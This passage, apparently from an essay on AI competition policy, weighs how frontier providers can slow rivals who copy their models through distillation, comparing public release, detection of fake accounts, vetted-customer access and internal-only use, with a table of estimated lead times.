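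Defenders benefit from open weights too. They can run a model privately and adapt it, and no company can change or withdraw it while they depend on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. This objection is about how long defenders need to adapt, and a longer lead would help the hospital most if it could use the guarded model in the meantime.

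### Keeping the strongest models back

A provider can avoid much of the fight against fake accounts by not selling its strongest model to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It can instead limit the model to vetted customers or use it only internally.

The earlier example can show how much time this might gain. If copying doubles the rival's pace, each month of copying replaces two months of independent work. The table assumes that vetted customers leak nothing and that older models don't help the rival learn the new skill.

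| What the provider does | Lead |
|---|---|
| Sells the model to everyone at once, without defences | 6 months |
| Sells it to everyone at once, with defences that undo half the gain | 9 months |
| Limits it to vetted customers for 4 months, then sells it without defences | 8 months |
| Limits it to vetted customers for 4 months, then sells it with defences | 10 months |
| Never sells it publicly | 12 months |

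In the third row, the rival works alone for four months, then does the remaining eight months' worth of work in four months by copying. The provider would have to hold the model back for six months to gain as much as it does from the defences. In practice, the delay would gain it less, because the rival could keep copying older models and would also benefit from the general skills learned from them.

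Detection lets the provider keep its customers, but the provider has to keep improving its detectors, and honest customers face wrongful bans, identity checks and broken software. Detection also has the least certain benefit of the three approaches, because the provider can't count the copying it misses.

Vetting costs the provider sales and excludes people who could use the model well. A government agency or a large bank can pass a check more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used software, although the volunteer may have more flaws to fix. Criminals can also steal a vetted customer's credentials. But a few hundred known customers are far easier to watch than millions of strangers, and an unusual volume of requests from one of them would be easy to notice.

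Restricting a model to internal use gives outsiders the least access, but it also helps defenders the least. They benefit from the extra months only to the extent that the company looks for flaws on their behalf or warns them what is coming. Customers also can't report the model's failures. The company gives up direct revenue while still paying to train and run the model. It can still use the model for its own research, which Ho thinks could eventually widen its lead over rivals.

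Lambert describes a compromise in which a company offers its best model only through its own products, not through an API. Developers who build on the API would lose access, and distillers could still collect answers by subscribing to the company's chat and coding products.

The value of holding models back also depends on what the leading companies do next. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed down to spend more time on safety. They divide Chinese capability into what China develops itself and what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. A rival that depends mainly on copying would slow down too once the models it copied stopped improving, while one that depends on its own research would keep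 closing the gap. They single out distillation because it may be both influential and relatively easy to fix.

No company can secure the lead by itself if others have equally capable models. Suppose one provider never sells its model, but two months later a competitor starts selling an equally capable one without defences against copying. A rival that started 12 months behind would then have ten months of work left and could finish it in five by copying the competitor's model, so the lead would be seven months instead of 12. The first provider would keep losing sales, but withholding its model would no longer add to the lead after the competitor's release.
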